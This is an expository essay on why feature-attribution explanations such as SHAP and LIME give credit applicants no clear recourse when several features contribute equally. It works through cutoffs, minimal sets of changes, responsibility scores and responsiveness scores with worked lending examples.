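# Why feature-attribution explanations give no recourse when several features contribute equally to a credit decision

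## How a credit model's refusal becomes a list of reasons

Many lenders decide on loan applications with the help of a statistical model that uses an applicant's records to estimate how likely the applicant is to default (fail to repay). If the estimate is too high, the lender refuses the loan, and US law requires it to give its principal reasons. A common way to find those reasons is feature attribution, a family of methods that give each item of information about the applicant a weight for its share in that estimate. The lender then lists the items with the largest weights in a letter. People who receive such a letter often want to know what to do to get the loan next time, and it is not obvious that a list of weights can help them. The problem is clearest when several weights are equal, because the list then doesn't even show them where to start.

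### From features to a decision

A feature is an item of information that the model uses, such as the debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income), the number of missed payments or the age of the oldest account. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo, describes the usual way to build a credit model. A lender takes the records of its past and current customers, notes which of them defaulted within some period such as a year, and fits a function that turns feature values at the time of application into a probability of default. The function's output for a new applicant, a number between 0 and 1, is the applicant's score. A high score here means high risk, whereas in the credit scores that consumers see it usually means low risk. The lender also picks a cutoff, approves applicants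 whose scores are at or below it, and refuses the rest. In practice, as Nair and colleagues point out, a person guided by the model may make the final decision, but for simplicity we assume that the cutoff decides.

A refusal is therefore a decision based on a prediction, not a prediction that the applicant will default. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) emphasize this distinction in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. The lender weighs the estimated risk against what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a repaid loan earns 1,000 dollars and a default costs 4,000. The lender breaks even when one loan in five goes bad, so a sensible cutoff is 20%. If a higher interest rate doubles the earnings, the break-even point rises to 33%, and the lender can accept people it would otherwise have turned away, even though their risk is the same.

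Credit models differ in how they combine features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a traditional scorecard as giving each category of a feature a fixed number of points and adding them up. Using 85% of one's credit limit therefore earns the same number of points in a fifteen-year-old file without a missed payment as in a two-year-old file with recent arrears, and anyone can read each feature's contribution off the card. Many newer models are gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of a long series of small branching rules. In these models, the effect of heavy card use can depend on payment history and the age of the file. When features interact in this way, somebody has to decide how to divide their joint effect between them.

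### What a weight measures

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines a feature attribution method as a function that takes a model and one person's feature values and returns a number for each feature, reflecting its relative contribution to the prediction. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a borrower has an above-average estimated probability of default, and the method attributes an increase of roughly 2.5% in that probability to the loan amount.

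A feature's contribution can only be measured against a baseline, a set of reference values to compare with the applicant's own. Nair and colleagues consider several baselines. The common choice is an applicant with excellent values on every feature, but they find the median or another percentile more reasonable. The most favourable baseline for the applicant would be the nearest point at which the lender would have approved them, but that point differs between applicants and depends on a boundary that the lender has only estimated.

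The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first, even when the model and the applicant's file stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example from simulated credit records, in which an applicant has a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and is using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributes most to the gap in scores. Compared with narrowly passing applicants whose payment histories are more similar, and who use 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributes most.

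With a baseline in hand, the sharing-out remains. The most widely used rule comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a credit model, it works like this. Start with every feature at its baseline value. Switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how far the estimated risk moves at each switch. Then do the same for every other order in which one could switch them, and average. A feature's average movement is its Shapley value. In symbols, for feature $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ features,

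$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the estimated risk when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With three features there are six orders and eight combinations of values to run through the model. A feature's effect when it comes first gets a weight of one third, its effect when it comes last gets another third, and its effects after each one of the other two get a sixth apiece.

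The averaging matters when features interact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.) Whichever feature is switched on second gets the whole 4, and the other gets nothing. Averaged over all orders, each feature gets 2.

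Most of what follows depends on two properties of the Shapley value, efficiency and symmetry. Efficiency means that the values add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and the baseline risk. Symmetry means that two features get the same value if they make the same difference to the estimate whatever other features have already switched. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these two conditions and two more: a feature that never moves the estimate gets zero, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. This uniqueness is a large part of its appeal to people who have to defend their explanations to a regulator. However, the conditions concern how to divide a total fairly, and don't cover the decision or how a person might change it.

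Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the rule into a general tool for machine learning called SHAP. Its baseline is the average prediction, which is what one would predict for an applicant without knowing anything about them. When a feature has not yet "joined", SHAP averages over the values it might have had. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Nair and colleagues use a variant, Baseline Shapley, that compares the applicant with one fixed reference record and so needs far less computing.

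*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another way to calculate the weights, called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME generates many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the credit model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, in which copies close to the original count for more. The linear model may use only a few features, and its coefficients are the weights. It describes how the credit model treats records similar to this applicant's and may be badly wrong for others. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's explanations have the same additive form as SHAP's, but that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce the Shapley values, so its weights may not add up to the estimate.

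### From weights to a letter

In the last step, lenders typically score every feature with SHAP or LIME and list the highest-scoring ones in the letter to the applicant, Cheon and colleagues report. The usual maximum is four. Software can turn each chosen feature into a reason code, which is a numbered stock phrase, such as one about card balances that are too high for the credit limit. Some procedures group related features first. In the Wells Fargo method, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, several measures of credit history may form a single factor, and the factors with the largest Shapley values become the reasons. The letter need not include the scores.

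*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter, written by a language model, that explains a loan refusal in more detail than most lenders would give. The applicant's estimated risk was 70%, and the cutoff was 25%. The strongest factor was the length of the loan, 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants, followed by a low checking account balance. The letter thus contains a score, a cutoff, a baseline (the approved applicants) and a ranking of factors. It also advises asking for a term closer to 18 months but does not estimate the risk at that length, so the reader cannot tell whether following the advice would close the 45-point gap or only a small part of it.

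### An applicant with three equal weights

In a simplified example with invented figures, a lender's model uses three features: whether the applicant has defaulted on an earlier debt, the debt-to-income ratio, and household capital, meaning savings and other assets. The baseline is a reference applicant with no prior default, a moderate ratio and adequate capital, whose estimated risk is 10%. A prior default, a high debt-to-income ratio and low household capital each add 10 percentage points. When someone with all three problems applies for a loan, the model estimates the risk at 40%, and the lender refuses.

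The features, at least, are realistic. Equifax's consumer help page, *Why was I declined credit?*, lists all three among its common grounds for refusal: a default on the credit report, doubtful ability to repay given income and existing debts, and too little in savings. Moneysmart, an Australian government site, defines a default here as a payment at least 60 days overdue on which debt collection has started. Clark (2026) reports in *Refi Denials Based on Credit History Decline in 2025* that the debt-to-income ratio was again the most common ground for refusing American home buyers in 2025.

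Each feature adds 10 points whichever of the others are present, so the order of switching makes no difference and each Shapley value is 10 points. The three values sum to the 30 points between the baseline and the applicant, as efficiency requires. The features also tie on the log-odds scale, even though the steps there are unequal. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, while going from 30% to 40% adds only 0.44. But each feature is switched first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, so by symmetry all three have the same value, about 0.60.

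The weights depend on the baseline. If the lender compared this applicant with people who also had little capital, the comparison would start at 20%, capital would get a weight of zero, and the other two features would keep their 10 points each. So "these three counted equally" means that they counted equally in the difference between this applicant and a particular reference applicant.

A letter with room for four reasons would list all three features, in no meaningful order. Unlike most applicants, the one in the example has also seen that the weights are equal.

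The applicant wants what is technically called recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines this as a person's ability to get the outcome he or she wants from a fixed model by altering features that are open to change, such as income, as opposed to age. Because the model is fixed, the applicant cannot count on the lender to relax its cutoff or retrain its model, and someone without recourse will be refused for as long as the lender uses that model. The applicant with three equal weights therefore needs to know whether some change within his or her power would bring approval, and if so which. One improvement might be enough, two together might be necessary, or nothing the applicant can do might suffice. The answer depends partly on the lender's cutoff, which was not used to calculate the weights.

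Much of the debate about credit explanations concerns other questions that are easily confused with this one, such as whether the weights are accurate. Shanklin and colleagues treat accuracy as the problem of faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reflects how the model behaves for a given input. It is a hard problem, and they show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The problem does not arise in the three-feature example, because the whole model fits in a sentence and anyone can check that the weights describe it correctly.

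Whether the refusal was justified is a separate question. The default on file might belong to somebody else, the model might predict badly, or the lender might be discriminating unlawfully. Cheon and colleagues list three aims for US refusal letters: to expose discrimination, to reveal errors in the record, and to support recourse. A letter can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a list naming the prior default may prompt an applicant to correct a mistake in the file, even if it doesn't support recourse. If the file is correct, the model is sound and the lender is within its rights, the applicant still has a 40% estimated risk and three weights of 10 points, and must decide whether to pay down debt, build up savings, do both, or apply somewhere else.

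## Why equal weights fit several different decision rules

Suppose three lenders use the same three-feature model and differ only in how much risk they accept. One refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 35%, another above 25%, and the strictest above 15%. The applicant with a prior default, a high debt-to-income ratio and low household capital has an estimated risk of 40%, so all three refuse. They calculate the same weights, 10 percentage points for each feature, and could send the same letter. But the most lenient lender would approve this applicant after one improvement, while the strictest would require all three.

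### One applicant, three cutoffs

For now, changing a feature means bringing it to its baseline value (no default on the record, a moderate ratio or adequate capital), whether or not the applicant could do this. Each change lowers the estimate by 10 points, so one change brings it to 30%, two to 20% and all three to 10%. At the 35% cutoff, any one change is enough. At 25%, the applicant needs any two, and at 15%, all three.

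A set of feature changes is minimal if it reverses the decision and no smaller part of it would. The 35% cutoff has three minimal sets, each with one feature. The 25% cutoff also has three, each with two features: default and ratio, default and capital, and ratio and capital. The 15% cutoff has only one, which contains all three features. A lender with a 5% cutoff would refuse even the reference applicant, so no set of these changes would work, though the weights would still be 10 points each.

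The weights stay the same because the cutoff has no place in the formula for them. The Shapley value divides up the distance between the baseline risk and the applicant's risk, here from 10% to 40%. The applicant needs to know about a different distance, the one between 40% and the cutoff. If the letter gave the score and the cutoff as well as the weights, the rest would be easy in this example. With a score $p$, a cutoff $c$ and an equal weight $w$ for each feature, the number of changes needed is

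$$k=\left\lceil \frac{p-c}{w}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The gaps of 5, 15 and 25 points give one, two and three changes.

The formula only works if a feature has the same effect whatever values the others have. In the model from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the log-odds only in combination, and each gets a weight of 2. If the applicant is 3 above the cutoff, the formula gives two changes, but either change alone would remove the whole 4. If instead either problem alone adds the full 4 and the other then adds nothing, the weights are again 2 and 2. For an applicant with both problems who is 1 above the cutoff, the formula gives one change, but that change would not move the score.

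Someone who plans to change one feature needs to know its effect while the others stay the same. This is the feature's effect when it is switched last, which with three features gets only a third of the weight in the Shapley value. The rest of the weight goes to the feature's effects on imaginary applicants who have fewer problems. *Null importance* (2026) draws the same distinction for a feature's contribution to a model's accuracy, which can be zero when all other features are available even though its average over all subsets is not. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which one feature affects the outcome only through a second, and the second only through a third. The first feature adds no information once the third is known, yet its Shapley value is positive. Both papers deal with features' importance to a model as a whole, but the arithmetic is the same for one applicant's score.

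### Weights on the decision instead of the score

Explaining the decision instead of the score still gives the three features equal weights, whichever of the three cutoffs the lender uses. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the lender would refuse an applicant who has only the problems in $S$, and 0 if the lender would approve. The Shapley values of $v$ add up to 1, because all three lenders would approve the reference applicant and refuse the real one. The three features get the same value by symmetry, so each gets 1/3.

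The calculation shows where the difference between the lenders disappears. Start with the reference applicant and add the problems one at a time. At the 35% cutoff, the decision turns from approval to refusal when the third problem arrives, and whichever feature comes third gets the whole 1. At 25%, the second problem tips the decision, and at 15% the first. So the 1 goes to a different position in the order each time. But over the six possible orders, each feature comes first twice, second twice and third twice, and the average is the same:

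$$\phi_i^{35\%}=\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1,\qquad \phi_i^{25\%}=\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1,\qquad \phi_i^{15\%}=\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1$$

With ten interchangeable features, each would get 0.1 whether approval took one change or all ten.

| Cutoff | Changes needed | Minimal sets of changes | Weight of each feature in the score | Weight of each feature in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | any one | {default}, {ratio}, {capital} | 10 points | 1/3 |
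| 25% | any two | {default, ratio}, {default, capital}, {ratio, capital} | 10 points | 1/3 |
| 15% | all three | {default, ratio, capital} | 10 points | 1/3 |

The three lenders also have different grounds for refusing. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal group of features whose values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take. At the 15% cutoff, each problem is a sufficient reason for refusal, since a single problem puts the estimate at 20%. At 25%, any two problems together are a sufficient reason, and at 35%, it takes all three. The more problems a lender needs in order to refuse, the easier the refusal is to undo. The same paper calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason and relevant if it belongs to at least one. The prior default is necessary to the refusal at 35% and relevant but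 not necessary at 25% and 15%, but a letter that names it among the principal reasons would be accurate in all three cases.

### Same weights, different rules

The three-cutoff example keeps the model fixed and moves the cutoff. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reach the same conclusion by keeping the cutoff fixed and changing the scoring formula. They propose that an explanation of a decision should be a set of features that is causal and irreducible. Causal means that setting those features to chosen reference values changes the decision, and irreducible means that no smaller part of the set does. If $C$ is the decision procedure, $I$ the applicant's record and $I'(E)$ the record after the features in $E$ have taken their reference values, then $E$ is an explanation when

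$$C(I'(E))\neq C(I)\quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E'))=C(I)\ \text{ for every } E'\subsetneq E.$$

This is another term for a minimal set of changes. "Causal" refers to what the lender's system would do with different inputs, not to what makes people default.

The paper then gives three small examples. Each has three features, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, which all equal 1 in the case to be explained and have a reference value of 0. The system acts (in our setting, refuses credit) when the score is at least 1.

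In the first example the score is $A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$, which equals 22. SHAP gives $A_3$ the largest weight, 10, against 6 each for $A_1$ and $A_2$. But $A_3$ can't affect the decision. Without it the score drops from 22 to 2, which is still above the threshold, and if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both absent the score is 0 with or without it. The only minimal set of features whose removal changes the decision is $A_1$ and $A_2$ together. When SHAP is applied to the decision instead of the score, the weight of $A_3$ correctly drops to 0, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ get 0.5 each.

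The second example has the score $A_1A_2$. The weights on the decision are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but now changing either $A_1$ or $A_2$ alone is enough to change the decision. Someone who had only the weights could not tell whether they needed to change one feature or both.

In the third example, the score is 1 if all three features are present, or if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present alone, and 0 otherwise. The weights are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but here changing any one of the three features would reverse the decision. $A_3$ has zero weight because adding it raises the score in some orders and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel.

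The third example probably matters least for lending, because it needs a rule under which adding a problem can turn a refusal into an approval. The system refuses when only $A_1$ is present but approves when $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both present. Lenders have good reason to avoid such rules, and Nair and colleagues count monotonicity (a worse value never improves the outcome) among the desirable properties of a credit model. In a monotone model, a feature's effects all have the same sign and can't cancel, so a feature with zero weight on the decision makes no difference in any combination of the applicant's values and the baseline's. The first two examples are monotone and are enough to show that equal weights are compatible with different rules.

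### A real loan file

To test whether this happens outside invented formulas, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used records from Lending Club, an online platform where individuals fund each other's loans. They selected 71,938 three-year loans with a 13% interest rate and fitted a logistic regression on 70% of them. The model used twelve features, including loan amount, annual income, debt-to-income ratio and length of credit history. A simulated lender then refused every applicant in the remaining 30% whose estimated risk was above 23%. For four refused applicants, the researchers compared SHAP weights calculated for the decision with the results of a search for minimal sets of changes that would reverse the refusal. Changing a feature meant setting it to the average.

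The loan amount had the largest weight for all four applicants. For Loan 1, an applicant who wanted 28,000 dollars, the search found six minimal sets. One was a smaller loan by itself, and the other five combined a higher income with something else, such as a longer credit history. Loan 4 had the same most important features according to SHAP, but it had fifteen minimal sets, and only the smaller loan was also on Loan 1's list. An average income would have been enough for Loan 4 but not for Loan 1.

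They next restricted Loan 4 to two features, assuming an applicant can ask for less money or document more income but can't do much about the rest. The requested amount was $12,372 above average and the income $15,065 below. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one to the average was enough for approval. Then they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each feature a weight of 0.5.

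This is the three-cutoff example with two features and a real file. A logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so the result isn't due to an unusually complex model. However, the lender is simulated, and everyone in the data had received a loan. The study shows that a modest change in the cutoff can change what an applicant must do without changing the weights, but it examines too few files to show how often this happens.

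Minimal sets also depend on the choice of baseline. Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the overall averages with the values expected for an approved applicant with otherwise similar characteristics. Against this baseline, Loan 4's requested amount was almost exactly as expected, but the income was $32,926 too low. The fifteen minimal sets shrank to one, a higher income. A list of minimal sets shows what would have to change, but only for changes to the values someone chose to test.

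### Counting the other changes

It is possible to give each feature a single number that does distinguish the three lenders. The idea comes from work on actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, though it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote contributed. Five other supporters would have to switch before any given vote became decisive. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility as

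$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before this one makes the difference. Each voter's responsibility is 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. If no combination of other changes would make the vote decisive, its responsibility is 0.

We can treat the applicant's three problems as votes for refusal. At the 35% cutoff, changing any one of them would reverse the refusal, so each has responsibility 1. At 25%, one other problem has to change before a given problem becomes decisive, so each has responsibility 1/2. At 15%, both others have to change first, so each has responsibility 1/3. Another of Chockler and Halpern's examples has the same structure as the 15% case. A program has to reach a certain condition at some point, and reaches it in three separate states. Each state has responsibility 1/3, because the program would still meet the requirement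 if the condition failed in any two of them.

The responsibilities sum to 3, 3/2 and 1 for the three lenders, but efficiency requires the Shapley values to sum to 1 for each lender. Because the three features are interchangeable, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3 in all three cases. Efficiency makes the Shapley value attractive for dividing a total, but it also prevents the Shapley value from distinguishing these lenders.

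In *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, Bertossi (2023) applies the responsibility score to a refused loan. The applicant is an 18-year-old plumber who earns 70,000 and lives in Harlem. The system would approve the loan if the applicant were 25, so age gets a score of 1. Raising the income to 80,000 leads to approval only if the address also changes to Brooklyn, so income gets 1/2. Bertossi points out that the simple score suits features with two values. If 25 were the only age that led to approval, a score of 1 would exaggerate the importance of age. His generalized version therefore averages over the values a feature could take. The score is also hard to compute in general, since it may require searching every combination of features, although a model with twelve two-valued features has only 4,096 combinations. However, *Causality and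 Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

But the score gives the number of other changes without identifying them. Suppose that in the three-feature model a prior default still adds 10 points by itself, but a high debt-to-income ratio and low capital now add nothing separately and 20 points together, perhaps because savings can carry a borrower through a period of heavy repayments. The applicant's estimate is still 40%, and the Shapley values are still 10 points each. At the 15% cutoff, each feature has a responsibility of 1/2, so two changes are needed. One of them has to be the default, because improving only the ratio and the capital leaves the estimate at 20%, and the lender refuses. Only the minimal sets, {default, ratio} and {default, capital}, contain this information.

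### What equality adds to the problem

Unequal weights don't reveal what is enough for approval either, because the changes required depend on the cutoff even when the weights stay the same. In a model without interactions, the default might contribute 20 points, the ratio 6 and the capital 4, with the estimate again at 40% and the baseline at 10%. At the 35% cutoff, either clearing the default or improving the ratio would be enough, but building up capital would leave the estimate at 36%. At 25%, only clearing the default would be enough. At 15%, the applicant would have to clear the default and improve the ratio.

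An applicant with these weights at least has a sensible order to follow, from the largest weight down. In this example, that order leads to approval with the fewest possible changes at all three cutoffs. There is some evidence that the method works on real data too. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a logistic regression to Lending Club records and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in that order, and recorded how fast the log-odds of default fell. They compared interventional Shapley values, which give weight only to features the model uses, with observational ones, which also spread weight to correlated features, including some the model may ignore. The interventional ranking brought the log-odds down much faster. This is expected in a linear model,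 because the top-ranked feature has the largest product of coefficient and distance from the average, and setting it to the average removes exactly that amount from the log-odds.

The experiment gives limited support for starting at the top of an interventional list. Chen and colleagues measured how far the log-odds fell, not how many applicants ended up below a cutoff, and they compared two kinds of Shapley ranking with each other but not with a direct search for the smallest sufficient set. Interactions between features can also make the method fail. In the first formula from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, someone who changed $A_3$ first because of its weight of 10 would lower the score by 20 and be no closer to a different decision.

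Equal weights take away even this starting point, and how much that matters depends on the model. If the model has no interactions, the applicant can make the changes in any order, starting with the easiest, but still doesn't know how many it will take. If it has interactions, equal weights can wrongly suggest that the features are interchangeable. In the altered model, where the ratio and the capital matter only together, all three weights are 10 points. At a cutoff of 25%, improving the ratio or building up capital lowers the estimate to 20%, and the lender approves. Clearing the default lowers it only to 30%, so an applicant who picks one of the three changes at random has a one in three chance of being refused again.

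Weights on the decision would help in this last case. They are 0 for the default and 1/2 each for the ratio and the capital, so they correctly rule out starting with the default. But a rule that requires both the ratio and the capital to change can produce the same weights, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate with their first two formulas.

### Near-ties and the limit of four reasons

Exact ties are rare in models with many features, but near-ties can also cause problems when Shapley values are estimated. The number of feature combinations doubles with each feature added, so software for larger models usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a credit-scoring example in which someone runs SHAP twice on the same applicant and model, with different random seeds, and gets two different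 sets of important features.

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) measured how reliable feature-importance rankings are. One of the neural networks they tested was trained on German Credit, a standard collection of 1,000 loan records with 20 features. They drew 30 records at random, ran the sampling procedures 50 times on each, and tested how many of the top ranks they could confirm. When they allowed a 5% chance of error, they could not confirm even the highest-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the records. When they allowed a 20% chance, they could confirm the top two ranks for the typical record.

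Their formula for the number of samples explains why near-ties are so troublesome. To separate features $i$ and $j$, one needs roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

samples for each, where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the estimated Shapley values, $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ measure how much individual samples vary, and $z$ depends on the confidence required. Halving the gap between the two features quadruples the work. As the gap approaches zero, the number of samples grows without limit, and if two features are exactly equal there is no true ranking to find.

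Lenders rarely need a complete ranking, only the few features that go into the letter. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the bank J.P. Morgan, presents a faster method for finding these. It stops sampling once it is clear which features belong at the top, and does most of its sampling on those near the boundary. For refused applicants in the German Credit data, one standard method needed about 221,000 runs of the model to find the top four features, and the faster version needed about 28,000. The method needs fewer runs partly because it accepts any feature whose value is within a small margin of the true fourth-highest (0.005 in the main experiment), and it does not guarantee the order of the four.

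This tolerance is reasonable if the purpose is to report large contributions, since a feature that narrowly misses fourth place contributed almost as much as the one listed. But the omission can still matter a good deal to the applicant. Suppose that five features each contribute 6 points to an estimate of 40%, with the baseline at 10% as before. The letter has room for four, so chance or an arbitrary rule decides which one to leave out. At the 15% cutoff, an applicant who corrects all four listed problems gets down to 16%, and the lender refuses again because of the feature the letter omitted. At 35%, correcting any one of the five would have been enough, so the omission only matters if the missing feature is the one this applicant could most easily have changed.

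A lender can avoid the sampling noise by calculating the values exactly, which is practical for models with few features and for some other kinds, such as decision trees. This makes the list reproducible, but a list of four features still leaves out one of five equal ones.

### What the weights were designed for

Defenders of feature attribution can reply that this argument criticizes it for not explaining decisions, which it was never meant to do. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features, and they do so correctly in the three-lender example. The division should be the same in each case because the model, the applicant and the baseline are the same. Fernández-Loría and colleagues largely agree, and say explicitly that their argument is no indictment of importance weights, because "they were not designed to explain system decisions". An analyst at a bank who wants to know why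 the model considers one applicant riskier than another is asking about the score, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues, recommends SHAP for finding out what a model is doing. It warns that using SHAP to decide what to change in order to get a different outcome can often mislead. The article is mainly about correlations that are not causal, which is a different problem from the missing cutoff, but it draws the same distinction between describing a prediction and choosing an action.

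This reply is a convincing defence of the mathematics, but a weaker defence of sending the weights, or a list drawn from them, to someone who wants to know what to do next. The method's supporters have not always kept to the narrower claim either. Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Su-In Lee, the two researchers who introduced SHAP, motivate their lending experiment with refused applicants who want to know what they would have to change to get a loan.

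*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes the strongest case that attributions can guide an applicant, provided that someone chooses the baseline with that applicant in mind. In its example, an applicant called Ruth compares herself with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. She asked for more money than the group's average, but this did not hurt her chances and may have helped slightly. Her loan was also about twice as long as the group's average, which lowered her chances considerably. The paper calls this result highly actionable because it directs her towards a shorter loan. If a shorter loan is too burdensome, she can repeat the comparison with successful applicants who took longer loans.

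Ruth learns that she can stop worrying about the amount and that the loan's length is the main thing to try changing. But she can't tell from its weight how much shorter the loan has to be, or whether shortening it would be enough without other changes. Her example is also easy because a single feature stands out. If the loan's length, her savings and her existing debts had all lowered her chances equally, the comparison would have left her with the same three possibilities as the applicant in our example.

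If the lender would approve the reference applicant, matching that applicant on every feature does guarantee approval, because the two records would then be identical. Our applicant can therefore be sure that three changes would satisfy any of the three lenders. This is useful at the 15% cutoff, but at 35% one change would be enough. Martens and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a refused applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features when an additional 200 dollars of income would have been sufficient.

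## Which features the applicant can change, and whether changing them helps

Our applicant can't match the reference record on all three features, because one of them is whether the applicant has ever defaulted, and this applicant has. Paying off the old debt wouldn't change this feature, which stays "yes" for as long as the default is on file. The applicant may be able to improve the other two features by paying down debt and building up savings over some months or years, and we assume for now that both can reach their baseline values.

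### Contributing, actionable and responsive features

A feature contributes to a refusal if it accounts for part of the gap between the baseline risk and the applicant's. It is actionable if the applicant can change it at all, and responsive if the applicant can get approved by changing it alone. The default, the ratio and the capital each contribute 10 points, but only the ratio and the capital are actionable. Whether they are also responsive depends on the cutoff.

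The same three equal reasons can leave an applicant with different options, depending on the cutoff. With the default on file, the applicant's estimated risk can be 40% (no change), 30% (one improvement) or 20% (both). At the 35% cutoff, either improvement is enough, so the applicant can pick the easier one. At 25%, the applicant needs both. At 15%, both improvements still leave the estimate 5 points too high, so the applicant needs to make both and wait for the default to leave the record.

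How much waiting helps depends on the lender's cutoff. With a 35% cutoff, waiting is a third option, because the estimate drops to 30% when the default disappears, even if nothing else changes. With a 25% cutoff, an applicant who waits needs only one of the two improvements.

### The responsiveness score

A list of reasons could name responsive features, meaning those the applicant could change to get a better decision, instead of the features that contributed to the decision. Cheon, Wernerfelt, Friedler and Ustun proposed this at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, along with a score for choosing the features.

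The calculation starts from actionability constraints, which are rules about how a person's record can change. Applicants cannot change their age. The number of late payments in a year must be a whole number from 0 to 12. The record cannot show that someone both owns and rents their home, and a savings balance requires a savings account. Some constraints also cover side effects, such as the applicant growing older while their account history lengthens. An analyst writes these rules in plain language and converts them into equations.

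The reachable set for a feature contains every record that the applicant could arrive at by changing that feature within the rules. The responsiveness score is the share of those records that the lender would approve:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\mid a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

$x$ is the applicant's record, $f$ is the lender's decision, and $A_j(x)$ is the set of possible changes to feature $j$, each equally likely to be selected. If the features have only a few values, a computer can list the whole reachable set. Otherwise, it draws a sample. The method works for any model because it requires only the model's output for each record.

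Cheon and colleagues illustrate this with a 24-year-old applicant who has three loans and no guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't).

| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | no | 24 | refuse |
| repay one loan | 2 | no | 24 | approve |
| repay two loans | 1 | no | 24 | refuse |
| repay all three | 0 | no | 24 | approve |
| find a guarantor | 3 | yes | 24 | approve |

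Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so that feature scores 2/3. The guarantor feature scores 1, because its only possible change leads to approval. Age scores 0, because the applicant cannot change it.

A feature such as the guarantor can also be responsive without contributing. If the reference applicant has no guarantor either, switching from the baseline value to the applicant's changes nothing, so the feature's Shapley value is zero. SHAP's averaging can make the value too small rather than zero. In a linear model, if 5% of applicants have a guarantor, the attribution for lacking one is a twentieth of the score gained by finding one. Acquiring a rare advantage can therefore be the quickest route to approval even when its absence ranks too low to appear in the letter.

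For our own applicant, with two possible values for each feature, the scores at the 35% cutoff are 0 for the default and 1 each for the ratio and the capital. A letter based on these scores would name two features, and changing either one would be enough to reverse the decision.

The score counts possible values without considering how hard they are to reach. Cheon and colleagues argue that naming the most responsive feature gives the best chance of success to people who don't know how far to change it. This holds if people pick their changes at random, but someone with three loans is more likely to repay one than all three. They suggest weighting the score by difficulty when the lender knows something about how hard the changes are.

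It also describes the score as an upper bound on true responsiveness, because real people face more constraints than the analyst has written down. This is correct for a score of zero, since removing options cannot create a successful one, but extra constraints can raise or lower a positive score. If the applicant in the table can afford to repay only one loan, the reachable set shrinks to the record with two loans, and the score rises from 2/3 to 1.

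### Lists of reasons on real loan data

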